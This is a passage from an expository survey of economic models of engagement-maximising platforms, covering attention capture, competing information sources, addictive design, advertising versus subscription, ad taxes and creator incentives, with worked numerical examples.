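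The platform's revenue depends heavily on this assumption. If reading the sponsored passage took even a little extra effort, a user who could recognise it would skip it, and the platform would earn nothing from her visit, though she would still have waited 23 minutes. The model therefore explains why a platform that depends on clicks would want to disguise its ads, but not how well the disguise works.

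In this case, the film-goer's final belief is extreme in the sense of Proposition 3, outside the range she would have chosen, only because she has also formed a view about phones. Researchers who tested the model by looking for overconfident users on such a platform would find none, at least on the questions that brought those users there.

### Platforms that earn in both ways

Hébert and Zhong note that a real platform probably earns some revenue from impressions and some from effective ads. To see how this changes the feed in the film example, suppose the platform earns m times as much from a nat of filler as from a nat of relevant information.

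At 92.4% certainty, cutting the relevant information by 0.010 nats makes the film-goer's choice worse by 0.008 but saves her 0.020 in time. The platform can use up the difference of 0.012 by adding 0.006 nats of filler. This is profitable only if filler earns at least 1.67 times as much per nat as relevant information, so a platform that earns only a little more per nat from ads than from other content has no reason to add them.

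| What earns money | How sure she becomes about the film | Minutes for relevant information | Minutes for filler | Average wait in minutes | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (user's own choice) | 73.1% | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0.240 |
| Filler only | 73.1% | 11 | 12 | 23 | 0 |
| Both, with filler earning three times as much | 81.8% | 22 | 10 | 32 | 0 |
| All attention equally | 92.4% | 42 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

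The user gains nothing under any form of payment. If advertisers switched from paying per impression to paying per click, the platform would change its content and shorten her visit, but she would be no better off.

A platform that earns from all attention gets 31 more minutes from the user than the feed she would choose, while one that earns only from filler gets 12 more. She loses 0.240 in both cases. Relevant information partly compensates her for the extra time, but filler does not. Filler therefore raises the joint gain of user and platform only if it earns the platform more than her time is worth. The narrow and deep feed would raise the joint gain if it earned the platform 38% of the value of her time.

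An ad can also be useful. A trailer for one of the two films might earn the platform money and help her decide, so G would depend partly on what she learns about films. Hébert and Zhong's model allows such cases, but its sharp predictions come from the two extremes.

### A teacher and a student

In Hébert and Zhong's second application, the platform is a teacher and the user is a student who wants only to pass a test. The teacher decides what to present but does not set the test.

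The platform that earns from all attention corresponds to a teacher who values everything the student learns, whether or not it is on the test. This teacher still teaches only what is on the test, because other material would take up the student's time without giving the student a reason to listen. The teacher achieves more learning by covering the test material in greater depth. With the film-goer's numbers and a single test question with two possible answers, the student answers correctly 92.4% of the time, instead of 73.1%, and learns nothing else.

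A teacher who cares only about material outside the test corresponds to the platform that earns only from filler. This teacher covers the test material exactly as well as the student would have chosen to learn it, and uses the rest of the student's patience to teach the other material. The student answers the test question correctly 73.1% of the time and could answer a question on the other material correctly 74% of the time.

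A teacher who values both subjects may still not get a student to learn both in depth. According to the calculation for mixed payments, the teacher will include the other material only if they value a nat of it at least 1.67 times as highly as a nat of test material. An examiner could change this more directly by adding the other material to the test, which would give the student a reason to learn it.

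Like the film-goer, the student gains nothing on balance from either teacher, but Hébert and Zhong call the extra learning more benign in this case. A student who cares only about the test may undervalue knowledge that will be useful later or that benefits other people. The extra time could then be well spent, but û would not reflect this because it includes only what the student cares about now.

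## Models with unlimited capacity, and models with competing sources

Hébert and Zhong model a single platform and a user with limited capacity. Other economists model users who can absorb any amount of information at once, and a single platform still leaves these users with none of the gain. When several sources compete for a user, she keeps most of the gain in some models and ends up knowing less in others.

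### The film-goer without a capacity limit

Suppose the film-goer could take in any amount of information instantly. A right choice is still worth 1 to her, a wrong one −1, and each unit of time she spends lowers her payoff by 2. On a feed of her own, she would learn at once which film is better and get a payoff of 1.

Hébert and Zhong work out what a platform would do instead if it earned money from her time. Knowing the answer is worth 1 more to her than guessing, and she loses 2 per unit of time by waiting, so she will wait at most 0.5 units on average. The platform can get all of this time by revealing the answer at a random moment, with a constant rate of 2 per unit of time. In any short period δ, she then has a 2δ chance of gaining 1 and loses 2δ by waiting, so she is always just willing to stay. Her expected payoff is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

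| | Capacity of 1 nat per unit of time | Unlimited capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty on her own feed | 73.1% | 100% |
| Certainty on the platform's feed | 92.4% | 100% |
| Average wait on her own feed, in minutes | 11 | 0 |
| Average wait on the platform's feed, in minutes | 42 | 50 |
| Welfare gap | 0.240 | 1 |

The capacity limit makes the welfare gap smaller because it reduces what the user could have gained on her own. If her capacity doubled, the gap would rise from 0.240 to 0.434, and at ten times the capacity it would be 0.861. A platform that earns from her time can always slow the feed down, so it takes all the benefit of her faster learning.

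When the user's capacity is unlimited, the platform affects only how soon she learns the answer. She ends up certain on either feed, so you could not tell from her final belief which one she had used. Hébert and Zhong point out that models with unlimited capacity therefore cannot produce the distortion in what she learns that appears when capacity is limited.

The extra waiting is also more wasteful when capacity is unlimited. The film-goer gets nothing for the extra 50 minutes, so she and the platform jointly lose unless the platform earns more from her time than it costs her. When capacity is limited, the extra minutes improve her choice, so the platform has to earn only 38% of that cost to avoid a joint loss.

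When the user's capacity is unlimited, it matters what the platform earns money from. In Hébert and Zhong's main model, the platform earns from the information the user processes, and processing takes time only because her capacity is limited. With unlimited capacity, that platform would earn just as much by revealing everything at once. The film-goer loses the full 1 only if the platform earns from the time she spends, including minutes in which she learns nothing.

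Unlimited capacity is a reasonable assumption for questions with one-sentence answers, such as who won last night's match. A site can make readers wait for the result, but they absorb it as soon as they see it. The limited-capacity model fits the heat pump example better, because a good answer there takes time to absorb.

### Fixed and random release dates

In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a feed can produce any possible pattern of visit lengths by telling the user nothing until some moment, which may be random, and then telling them everything.

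The film-goer cares only about the average wait, so the platform's choice between a fixed release after 50 minutes and a random one with the same average depends on how its revenue grows over a visit. If revenue grows with the square of the time spent, because the people who stay longest are the most likely to buy something, random release earns twice as much as fixed release. If revenue grows with the square root of time instead, because repeated ads lose their effect, random release earns 11% less, and the platform prefers fixed release.

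A capacity limit rules out this kind of fixed date. If the user knew that a decisive answer would arrive all at once at minute 50, she would have to process far more in that minute than her capacity allows. Random release stays within the limit because the chance of an answer in any one minute is small.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that a platform may want the user to become less certain as she waits. Suppose the film-goer starts out 60% sure of film A, the full answer is worth 0.8 to her, and she will wait 40 minutes for it on average. The platform can reveal the answer at a constant rate from the start. Alternatively, it can tell her immediately in a third of the cases in which A is better. If she hears nothing, her belief in A falls to 50%, the answer becomes worth 1, and she will wait another 50 minutes on average. She still expects to wait 40 minutes overall, because there was a 20%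 chance of immediate news. But the longest visits become longer, and a platform whose revenue grows with the square of time earns 25% more.

### Keeping the user without a promise

A fixed release date works only if the user trusts the platform to keep it. After 49 minutes, the platform would rather make her wait another 50 than give her the answer, and a user who foresees this won't start watching. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the platform can still do as well as if it could commit itself, by giving the user partial information along the way so that a promise is never her only reason to wait.

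Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024) derive formulas for such a feed in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*. For the undecided film-goer, the formulas give a feed that makes her 70% sure of one film after 20 minutes, 90% sure after 40 and certain after 50. Occasionally, a "plot twist" reverses her view, for example from 70% for film A to 70% for film B. The twists become rarer and larger over time. If she stops after 20 minutes, she can expect 0.4. If she waits the remaining 30 minutes, she gets 1 but loses 0.6 from waiting, which also leaves her 0.4. The platform has no reason to break its word, because she would leave if it tried to keep her longer.

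Releasing information at random, at a constant rate, requires no plot twists because the undecided film-goer is always just willing to stay. Hébert and Zhong prove that their diluted feed, which delivers one decisive item at a random moment, is credible for the same reason. If a user became surer while waiting, she would leave. If she became less sure, the remaining information would be worth more to her, and the platform would have an incentive to make her wait longer.

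An engagement-maximising platform can harm the user only if it can change her mind abruptly. Hébert and Zhong show that if there are two possible answers and her belief can move only gradually, the best the platform can do is give her the feed she would have chosen. The film-goer's belief would have to pass through 73.1% on its way to 92.4%, and she would leave when it reached 73.1%.

Koh and colleagues also consider general preferences over time. If both sides' payoffs are concave in time, so that each prefers a visit of predictable length to one of uncertain length, the best feed starts with a period of suspense in which nobody leaves. If both sides prefer uncertain length, there is no such period. This holds for any finite number of answers and choices.

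They also allow the platform to care about what the user finally does, which Hébert and Zhong exclude. In one of their examples, a prosecutor wants a conviction and values it more as publicity builds during the trial. The prosecutor's best strategy is to search for conclusive evidence of innocence. If it turns up, the trial ends early with an acquittal. Otherwise, the jury becomes steadily more convinced of guilt and convicts at the end, when a conviction is worth most.

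Some users like to be kept in suspense. Hébert and Zhong's model can include curiosity, but only as a value placed on what the user knows at the end of the visit. Koh and Sanguanmoo also analyse users who value information for reasons other than making a better choice, which could include enjoying how the news unfolds. If the plot twists were worth 0.2 in total to the film-goer, she would wait 60 minutes for the answer instead of 50, and again only break even.

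A platform can't create unlimited suspense from a single question. As a user goes from even odds to certainty, the squared changes in her belief add up to 0.25 on average, however the platform paces them. In a 2015 study by Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, as Koh and colleagues describe it, the most suspenseful story spreads these changes evenly, so that the remaining uncertainty falls at a constant rate.

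### Patience and prior opinions

People often care more about a delay now than about the same delay later. Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024), in *Getting the Agent to Wait*, model this with exponential discounting, in which a payoff loses a constant share of its value each period. Suppose a wrong choice is worth 0 and a right one is worth 1, losing half its value every 50 minutes. An undecided user can guess immediately and expect 0.5, so she will wait up to 50 minutes for information released at a fixed time. Discounting makes her prefer a random release time to a fixed one with the same average wait, so she will accept a random one with an average wait of 72 minutes.

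A platform that doesn't discount its revenue therefore chooses random release. A platform that discounts twice as fast as the user puts most weight on the first few minutes, and it earns 12.5% more from the fixed date because that guarantees those minutes. In general, Saeedi and colleagues find gradual release when the user is less patient than the platform, and abrupt release after a delay when the platform is less patient.

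In their other main result, the user and the platform have different opinions about the answer, and each knows the other's opinion. The platform can then make a promise that the user values highly but that the platform does not expect to have to keep. Saeedi and colleagues call this *catering to the bias*.

The film-goer example shows how this works, even if she values every minute of her time equally. Suppose she is 70% sure that film A is better, while the platform thinks the odds are even. If the platform released the answer at a constant rate, she would wait 30 minutes on average. Suppose it instead tells her immediately in four out of seven cases in which A is better. She then thinks she has a 40% chance of hearing immediately. If she hears nothing, her belief in A falls to 50%, and she is willing to wait 50 minutes on average. At the outset, she still expects a visit of 30 minutes,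 but the platform expects 36 because it thinks A is less likely to be better.

If the platform's opinion is correct, catering reduces her average payoff from 0.4 to 0.286. She still does better than if she had acted on her hunch, which would have given her an average payoff of 0. The rule that the user gains nothing therefore holds only when her payoff is compared with her own estimate of what she could achieve without the feed.

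When the user is more patient than the platform, the platform always caters to her bias. It first reveals nothing, then gradually reveals the answer she favours if it is correct, and finally reveals the other answer. When the platform is more patient, it caters only if the two opinions are far enough apart. Catering differs from telling users what they want to hear because the confirming news is true and its absence counts against their view. Users who stay longest therefore become less attached to what they first believed.

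Saeedi and colleagues also compare personalised feeds with a common feed for two groups of users whose opinions the platform can't observe. A common feed must inform people faster to keep both groups watching, but one group may leave before it is certain of the answer. Users with personalised feeds wait longer and leave only when they are certain. In numerical simulations, polarisation appeared under both kinds of feed and was not clearly worse under personalisation. The users in these simulations, like Hébert and Zhong's, know how the platform selects its news.

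### Sources that compete for attention

When a rival source is available, a user who leaves the feed has a better option than acting on what she already believes. *Dynamic Competition for Attention* (Knoepfle, 2024) models several sources that each hold part of the information a user wants. In each round, every source announces what it will reveal and with what probability. The user then spends one unit of attention on one source, or stops and acts. No source can make promises about later rounds.

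A source with no rivals takes all of the user's surplus, as in Hébert and Zhong's model. It does this by making all-or-nothing offers, which reveal everything it knows with some probability and nothing otherwise.

When sources compete for attention, the outcome depends on whether they are *substitutes*, meaning that each one's information is worth more to the reader when the others have revealed less. If they are, there is an equilibrium in which the reader learns all the sources' information in the least possible time. Each source then receives only as much attention as its information would be worth to a reader who had already heard from all the others.

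Suppose the film-goer can consult several reviewers. Each has a 60% chance of holding conclusive evidence about which film is better, independently of the others. A lone reviewer's information is worth 0.6 to her, so she spends 30 minutes on it and gains nothing on balance. With two reviewers, each one's information matters only if the other has no evidence, so it adds only 0.24, and each can hold her for only 12 minutes.

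| Independent reviewers | Chance that at least one has evidence | Average time spent, in minutes | User's gain | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 84% | 24 | 0.360 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 94% | 14 | 0.648 | 0.288 |
| 5 | 99% | 4 | 0.913 | 0.077 |

The welfare gap here is the value of the time the user spends, since she could learn everything immediately if she controlled the sources. Knoepfle proves that the gap disappears as the number of sources grows, provided that each source receives its information independently and in the same way.

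A merger would undo the benefit, because a company that owned both reviewers would keep the reader for 42 minutes and leave her with nothing. Knoepfle shows more generally that readers lose when fewer sources hold the same total information. But overlap between separately owned sources can help readers. If two reviewers know much the same things, the reader learns less in total, but neither can demand much of her attention for information the other could also give her.

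Competition can fail completely when sources complement each other. If one site has information about which of two films is longer, and another about whether long films suit the reader's taste, neither fact helps her without the other. Knoepfle gives an example in which such dependence stops the reader from learning anything. Even with substitutes, he proves only that the fast equilibrium exists, and it is the best one for the reader.

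### When more sources leave people knowing less

Knoepfle's reader sees every offer in each round before she spends any attention. In *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2017), the consumer must spend effort even to find out which offers deserve a closer look. Each expert in this model wants her to take a particular action, such as buying a product, and can send a truthful cue about how promising that action is. Before examining any offer in detail, she decides whether to read the cues.

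At first, cheaper communication helps the decision-maker by giving her more offers to choose from. But as it becomes cheaper still, experts with less attractive offers also find it worthwhile to compete for her attention. The average quality of offers falls, and she has to read more cues to find a good one. Eventually she stops reading them and picks at random. Persson calls this *information overload*.

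Suppose, for illustration, that a good offer is worth 10 to her, a bad one is worth nothing, and reading each cue reduces her payoff by 1. If half the offers are good, she needs two cues on average to find one and gains 8. If a fifth are good, she gains 5. If only a tenth are good, the reading needed to find one would cancel out its value, so she picks at random and gains 1 on average. Each expert who enters the market ignores how much harder he makes it for people to find someone else's offer.

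A single firm can cause the same overload deliberately. Persson shows that if the law requires a firm to disclose an unwelcome fact, the firm may bury it among irrelevant ones. If the law also requires simple explanations, the firm may make the product itself more complicated.

Persson and Knoepfle therefore disagree about competition mainly because they make different assumptions about how much effort it takes to compare sources. Knoepfle's result would apply best to a reader choosing among a few sites whose quality she already knows. On a feed where anyone can post, sorting good items from bad takes effort, as in Persson's model. A platform's ranking could reduce that effort, but a platform that earns money from the reader's time may prefer to use the ranking to keep her waiting.

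### Firms that want to be chosen

Jain and Whitmeyer (2020) reach a result more favourable to competition in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*. Each of two firms decides how much a consumer can learn about its product, and each wants only to be chosen. In one example, drug companies publish research, and a doctor decides how much of it to read. The doctor can ignore any part of it, and learning less takes less effort.

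If attention takes enough effort, there is an equilibrium in which the consumer learns exactly what she would have learned if she had controlled both firms' information, so the welfare gap is zero. Suppose each product has a 50% chance of being good, a good product is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and moving her belief that a product is good from 0.5 to x lowers her payoff by (x − 0.5)². One optimal strategy is to examine one product until she is either 75% or 25% sure that it is good. At 75% she buys it, and at 25% she buys the other product without examining it. If the firm whose product she planned to examine hid information, she would examine the rival's product instead and be just as likely to buy a good product, and the firm would gain nothing.

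This argument depends on attention taking effort. When it takes little or none, the consumer wants to learn about both products, so neither firm's information can fully replace the other's. Jain and Whitmeyer show that competing firms then no longer give her everything she wants.

These firms earn nothing from the time she spends reading. A firm that earned money from that time would have a reason to prolong her visit even if this didn't affect her choice. Jain and Whitmeyer's result is therefore better evidence about competing advertisers than about competing feeds.

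### Competing sellers on one platform

Shopping sites combine the two motives, because sellers compete for customers on pages that a single platform designs. *Feasible Search Behavior* (Sato and Shirakawa, 2026) is motivated by companies such as Amazon and Yelp, which earn advertising revenue when people visit product or business pages. Opening each page takes the consumer effort, and the platform decides how much she learns from it.

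Suppose a user is choosing between two products, each worth 1 or 0 to her with equal probability. She must open a product's page before she can buy it, and each page she opens reduces her gain by 0.1. If the pages fully revealed the products' values, she would stop at the first good product, open 1.5 pages on average and gain 0.6. The platform can get her to open more pages by revealing less. Suppose each page has a one-in-six chance of showing that the product is certainly good, and otherwise lowers her estimate of its value from 0.5 to 0.4. If the first page lowers her estimate, opening the second is only just worthwhile. She then opens 1.83 pages on average and gains 0.4, the same as if the pages contained no information.

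Sato and Shirakawa prove that, for any number of products, one page design supports every pattern of page visits that any design could produce, and leaves the consumer no better off than with no information. The platform can therefore use the same design whichever pages it wants people to visit. If the products are similar enough, the result also holds for a platform that earns commissions on sales.

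Competition between the sellers changes prices but not which patterns of visits are possible. Under the platform's design, the consumer is equally willing to start with any page, so a seller can attract her with a very small discount. Sellers undercut each other until the price is zero, and the saving may make up for the poor information. A free feed has no price to cut, so its users could not gain this way.

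### An adviser who means well

A source may also limit information without wanting to waste anyone's time. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei consider an adviser who wants the same decision as the person they advise but does not share the effort of paying attention. According to Jain and Whitmeyer, the paper identifies conditions under which the adviser would withhold information to redirect that person's attention.

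A doctor may leave minor side effects out of a leaflet so that the patient reads about a dangerous interaction with another drug. The patient then makes a safer decision. But if she weighs her own effort correctly and can skip whatever she likes, the shorter leaflet can't make her better off by her own standards, because she could have read the same part of the longer one. To have a reason to withhold the rest, the doctor must give more weight to the decision, or less to the effort of reading, than the patient does.

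## Models with weak self-control, advertising choices and content creators

In the models so far, the user does what she thinks best. But many people regret the time they spend on feeds, so a platform that judges what they want by what they watch may get this wrong. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. The platform in their model has no advertisers to please and aims only to make its users happy, but all it can observe is how long they stay.

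### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treat the reflective self's preferences as what she really wants. When an item appeals to her impulsive self, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that she may find it hard to leave.

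Four numbers describe the feed and the user's alternatives:

- *Value* (v) is what an item is worth to her, on average, while she is still interested.
- *Outside value* (W) is what she could have gained elsewhere in the same time.
- *Span* (q) is the probability, after each item, that her reflective self wants another.
- *Moreishness* (p) is the probability that an item appeals to her impulsive self.

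Her reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, she gets nothing more from the feed but watches another p/(1 − p) items before she manages to leave. If she opens the app, her expected session length and payoff are therefore

session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

payoff = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose each video is worth 1.5 to a user, her time is worth 1 per video, and she wants ten videos on average (q = 0.9).

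| Moreishness | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9, if she started | 0, as she stays away | 0 (−4 if she started) |

A platform that made its videos steadily more moreish would see sessions grow from 10 videos to 15 and conclude that users liked the changes. One more increase would make them quit. But sessions also grow to 15 videos if the platform raises the span to 0.933 without adding any moreishness, and the user's payoff then rises from 5 to 7.5. The platform can't tell from session lengths alone which change it has made.

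The most engaging feed in the table gives the user no net benefit, as in Hébert and Zhong's model. Average welfare is therefore a poor way to tell which theory is right.

Moreish content can be good for the user, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose each video's value is 1.5 plus 0.4 times its moreishness. As moreishness rises to 0.5, the user watches more videos and her payoff increases, reaching its maximum of 6 at 11 videos. Sessions are longest when moreishness is about 0.9, where she watches 18.6 videos and gains nothing.

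Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and a lower value. The second case can arise even when the user has no trouble with self-control. A series of 20 instructional videos worth 1.1 each gives the user a payoff of 2, while a series of ten worth 1.5 each gives a payoff of 5, but a platform maximising engagement would choose the longer series. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's payoff.

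### What a well-meaning platform could measure

Surveys can mislead a platform that uses them to tell the two kinds of engagement apart. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when span exceeds moreishness, satisfaction eventually rises with session length. In the example with moreishness of 0.8, where span is higher, sessions of 30 videos leave the user 4.4 better off on average and sessions of nine leave her slightly worse off, because very long sessions mostly happen when she was actually interested. Long sessions would therefore correlate with satisfaction in a survey, even though moreishness has removed four-fifths of her potential gain. The platform would learn more by comparing users' answers before and after it changed the feed.

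It could also count how many people use the feed. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content is probably becoming more moreish, and people with more valuable alternatives are staying away.

Break reminders give the user's reflective self a chance to take over, and autoplay has the opposite effect. In the model, a break is an item with low value and low moreishness. Suppose one item in ten is a break that takes as long as a video and leaves the user's interest unchanged. At a moreishness of 0.8, the breaks raise her payoff from 1 to 1.3. At 0.5, they lower it from 4 to 3.1, because she loses more time to the breaks than they save her. Requiring the same breaks on every feed would therefore help some users and make others worse off.

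A longer list of recommendations gives the user better options but also more temptations. If each thumbnail independently has a 20% chance of tempting her impulsive self, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will.

### When a user can end up worse off than with no feed

A rational user who understands the feed can't be worse off on average with it than without it. A user with weak self-control can be, but only if her reflective self doesn't control the decision to start using the feed or bases that decision on a false estimate. In the basic model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to start and foresees the lapses, so the user's expected payoff never falls below zero.

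They describe how a video sent by a friend can get around this protection. It plays inside another app, so the user is watching before she has decided anything. With moreishness of 0.9, she loses the value of four videos' time on an average visit. Self-deception has the same effect. If she believes moreishness is 0.8 when it is 0.9, she expects to gain the value of one video's time from each visit but loses the value of four on average.

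The two accounts make different predictions about regret. The film-goer in Hébert and Zhong's model may regret a long wait, but she would make the same decision again, and her short visits make up for it. When the feed is very moreish, the user with weak self-control regrets the last part of most of her visits. She would say she wants to use the same feed less, whereas the film-goer would say she wants a faster feed.

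A rational user gains nothing from a time limit, because she can already leave whenever she likes. A user who knows she is impulsive would value one. With moreishness of 0.8, the best fixed limit is nine videos, which raises her payoff from 1 to 1.6, compared with 5 if she had no lapses. The gain is small because the limit also stops her on days when she wants to watch more. Low demand for time limits is therefore weak evidence of good self-control, especially since people who don't notice their lapses won't ask for limits either.

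No rational user would pay to lose access to a feed that she is free to ignore. Someone who keeps returning because of links might pay. In the example above, she would pay up to the value of four videos' time for each visit avoided. Someone who underestimates how strongly the feed draws her back would not pay, although she loses just as much. Willingness to pay to leave is thus strong evidence against the simple rational account, but unwillingness to pay does little to support that account.

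### Competition in addictive features

Weak self-control also changes the effects of competition. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, model platforms that can make their services more addictive. In their model, a more addictive service is worth less to the user overall but gives her more reason to spend an extra minute on it once she has joined. Examples of addictive features include intrusive notifications and the randomly filled loot boxes in video games.

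In one interpretation, a far-sighted self chooses which platforms to join, and short-sighted selves then decide how long to stay. Early use creates a habit, so the user later needs more time on the platform to get the same satisfaction. She foresees this and can refuse to join, so her payoff never falls below zero.

Each platform earns money from the time she gives it. Making its service more addictive wins it time from its rivals, but if it goes too far, she won't join. Competition strengthens both considerations. In one of Ichihashi and Kim's numerical examples, the user gets 1 − e^(−(a − d)) from spending time a on a platform with addictiveness d, and each unit of time costs her 0.5. Solving their equilibrium conditions for two limits on her total time gives:

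| | Addictiveness, limit of 0.5 | User's payoff, limit of 0.5 | Addictiveness, limit of 1 | User's payoff, limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One platform | 0 | 0.143 | 0.307 | 0 |
| Two platforms | 0.050 | 0.112 | 0.163 | 0.072 |

With a limit of 0.5, the user spends all her available time online anyway, so a single platform gains nothing from addictive features. Two platforms, however, use them to take time from each other. She would get 0.192 from two platforms without such features, so their rivalry more than cancels the benefit of a second service. With a limit of 1, a single platform can still get more of her time, and makes its service so addictive that she gains nothing from it. A competitor then helps her, because she can threaten to use only the other service.

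Ichihashi and Kim's case against competition at the lower limit assumes that a single platform leaves out addictive features when it already has all of the user's time and would earn the same with or without them. This assumption is unnecessary if such features cost money to develop. If they cost enough, competing platforms make their services more addictive than platforms maximising their joint profit would, however much time the user has. All the platforms would then earn more if they agreed to a common cap on addictiveness, so the industry would have a selfish reason to regulate itself.

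A legal limit on daily use can help even this far-sighted user, because platforms change their design in response. If the law cut her limit from 1 to 0.69, a single platform would drop its addictive features and her payoff would rise from 0 to 0.153. With two platforms, her payoff would rise from 0.072 to 0.107. A limit she set only for herself would not change the platforms' designs.

Ichihashi and Kim find that users can be better off with free, addictive services than with platforms that charge a flat fee, even though the latter earn nothing from time spent and so have no reason to be addictive. With two platforms and a limit of 0.5, each could charge a fee of 0.049, which would leave the user with 0.095, compared with 0.112 under the free services. A user who drops one addictive platform gets a lot from spending the freed time on the other, so each platform must offer her more to keep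 her.

### Advertising or subscription

In the models so far, ads harm users only by taking up their time. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) also models what happens when users buy the advertised product. A platform offers entertainment and chooses whether to show ads or charge for a subscription. The ads contain information about whether a product suits the user who sees them, but some users trust the ads too much.

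Suppose a product suits half of all users. An ad for it looks promising to half of the users it suits and to a quarter of the rest. A *sophisticated* user knows this, so a promising ad raises her belief that the product suits her from 50% to 67%, and an unpromising one lowers it to 40%. A *naive* user thinks an ad looks promising only if the product suits her, so a promising ad raises her belief to 100% and an unpromising one lowers it to 33%.

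The average belief among sophisticated users who see the ad stays at 50%. Some buy more and others less, but total sales don't change under the linear demand that Acemoglu and colleagues assume, so the seller would pay nothing to reach these users. The naive users' average belief rises to 58%, so all the advertising revenue comes from them.

The extra demand also raises the price. Suppose each user buys a quantity equal to 12 times her belief, minus the price, and the product costs nothing to make. Without ads, the seller charges 3 and each user gains 4.5 from her purchases. If half of the users are naive and all of them see the ad, the price rises to 3.25. The naive users' gain falls to 1.8 because promising ads lead them to buy too much. The sophisticated users' gain falls to 3.8, even though they see no ads. The seller earns 1.56 more per user, which is the most the platform can charge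 for the advertising.

In equilibrium, unless naive users' beliefs are close to the truth, the platform shows so many ads that only naive users join. They think the ads are useful, so they accept less entertainment than they otherwise would. Both naive and sophisticated users end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. Sophisticated users cannot avoid this loss by leaving, as rational users usually can, because the loss comes through the product's price. They would gain if the platform closed. With an ad-free subscription, the product's price would stay at 3, and the fee could at most cancel out what people gained from the entertainment.

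If the platform can offer several plans, it sells subscriptions to sophisticated users and gives naive ones a plan with many ads. Competition helps users less than usual. Two sellers of identical products would normally undercut each other until neither made a profit, but if their ads make people think the products differ, both can charge more. Rival platforms don't win naive users by cutting ads, because these users overvalue ads.

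All this depends on how many people misread ads and how badly. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a nine-year Facebook experiment in which ads reduced the service's value to the median user by less than 10%. They suggest that the main harm may therefore come from purchases and prices rather than annoyance. The experiment is also consistent with ads doing little harm of any kind.

### The dispute over taxing advertising

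Acemoglu and colleagues show that a proportional tax on digital advertising revenue can make consumers better off. Even a planner who cared only about users would show some ads for the information they provide, so Acemoglu and colleagues don't want to abolish advertising. In the example above, suppose the platform would earn 1.25 per user from subscriptions and 1.56 from advertising. A tax of more than 20% on advertising would then make subscriptions more profitable, and the price of the product would fall back to 3.

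Saeedi and colleagues model a platform that controls when a user learns an answer, and they remark that a flat tax need not change how such a platform keeps its users engaged. If the platform keeps half of every dollar, the feed that earned the most before the tax still earns the most after it. This holds as long as the tax isn't so high that the platform gives up on engagement. It would apply to two policies they mention, Maryland's tax on digital advertising by large companies, in force since 2021, and a flat 50% tax proposed by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson.

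The two arguments are compatible because they are based on different assumptions about what else the platform can sell. In the model of Saeedi and colleagues, the platform has no other source of income, so the tax takes part of its revenue and leaves the feed unchanged. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the platform can switch to subscriptions. A 10% tax would not be enough to make it switch in the example, so users could benefit only from how the government used the money. The case for the tax therefore depends on how close platforms are to preferring subscriptions, which cannot be determined from either model.

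### Irrelevant videos that motivate creators

Most platforms rely on creators for their content, and creators want an audience. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, study a platform that can sell its viewers' attention to advertisers or give it to creators as a reward for better work. They find that the most profitable feed shows some viewers content that isn't worth their time.

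For example, suppose a platform has 50 cookery fans, 50 sports fans and one creator for each topic. Every video or ad takes time that a viewer values at 1. A video on her own topic is worth 1.5 times its quality to her, and one on the other topic is worth nothing. Creators will put in one unit of effort for every 50 viewers, and each unit raises quality by 1.

If each fan sees only her own topic, quality is 1 and she gains 0.5. If everyone sees both videos, each creator has twice the audience and quality rises to 2. Each fan then gains 2 from the video she likes and loses 1 on the other, for a net gain of 1, so the platform can show her twice as many ads before she leaves. Unlike in Hébert and Zhong's model, a platform that earns from all attention has a reason to show irrelevant content here, because what one viewer watches improves what others see.

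Chen and colleagues find that this subsidy depends on a creator's ability. The platform leaves out creators with little ability, shows the work of middling ones mainly to people interested in their topic, and shows only the best creators' work to other audiences as well. When the platform can also pay creators, it rewards the most able with money instead of more exposure.

The platform's ad revenue affects this choice. In the example, to get a second unit of effort from the cookery creator, the platform must either pay 1 or show cookery videos to 50 sports fans. If an ad earns 0.03 per viewer, those fans' attention is worth 1.50, so the platform pays the creator and stops showing them cookery. A 50% tax on advertising would cut the value of their attention to 0.75, less than the payment of 1, and the irrelevant videos would return. Chen and colleagues make this point about European Union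 restrictions on targeted advertising, warning that the rules could make recommendations less accurate. A tax might therefore make the feed worse even if the platform stayed with advertising.

In their model, limits on personal data also make it harder for the platform to match viewers with creators, so it drops some niche topics. But the viewers who remain keep more of the gain, because the platform can't tell how much each of them would put up with.

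### Simulated feeds for different groups

*Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (Lee and Sundaram, 2026) uses simulations to compare feeds designed for different groups of people. In the model, each further post places a greater burden on a user than the one before, but she gives this burden too little weight. She also decides whether to continue based on how much she liked the last post.

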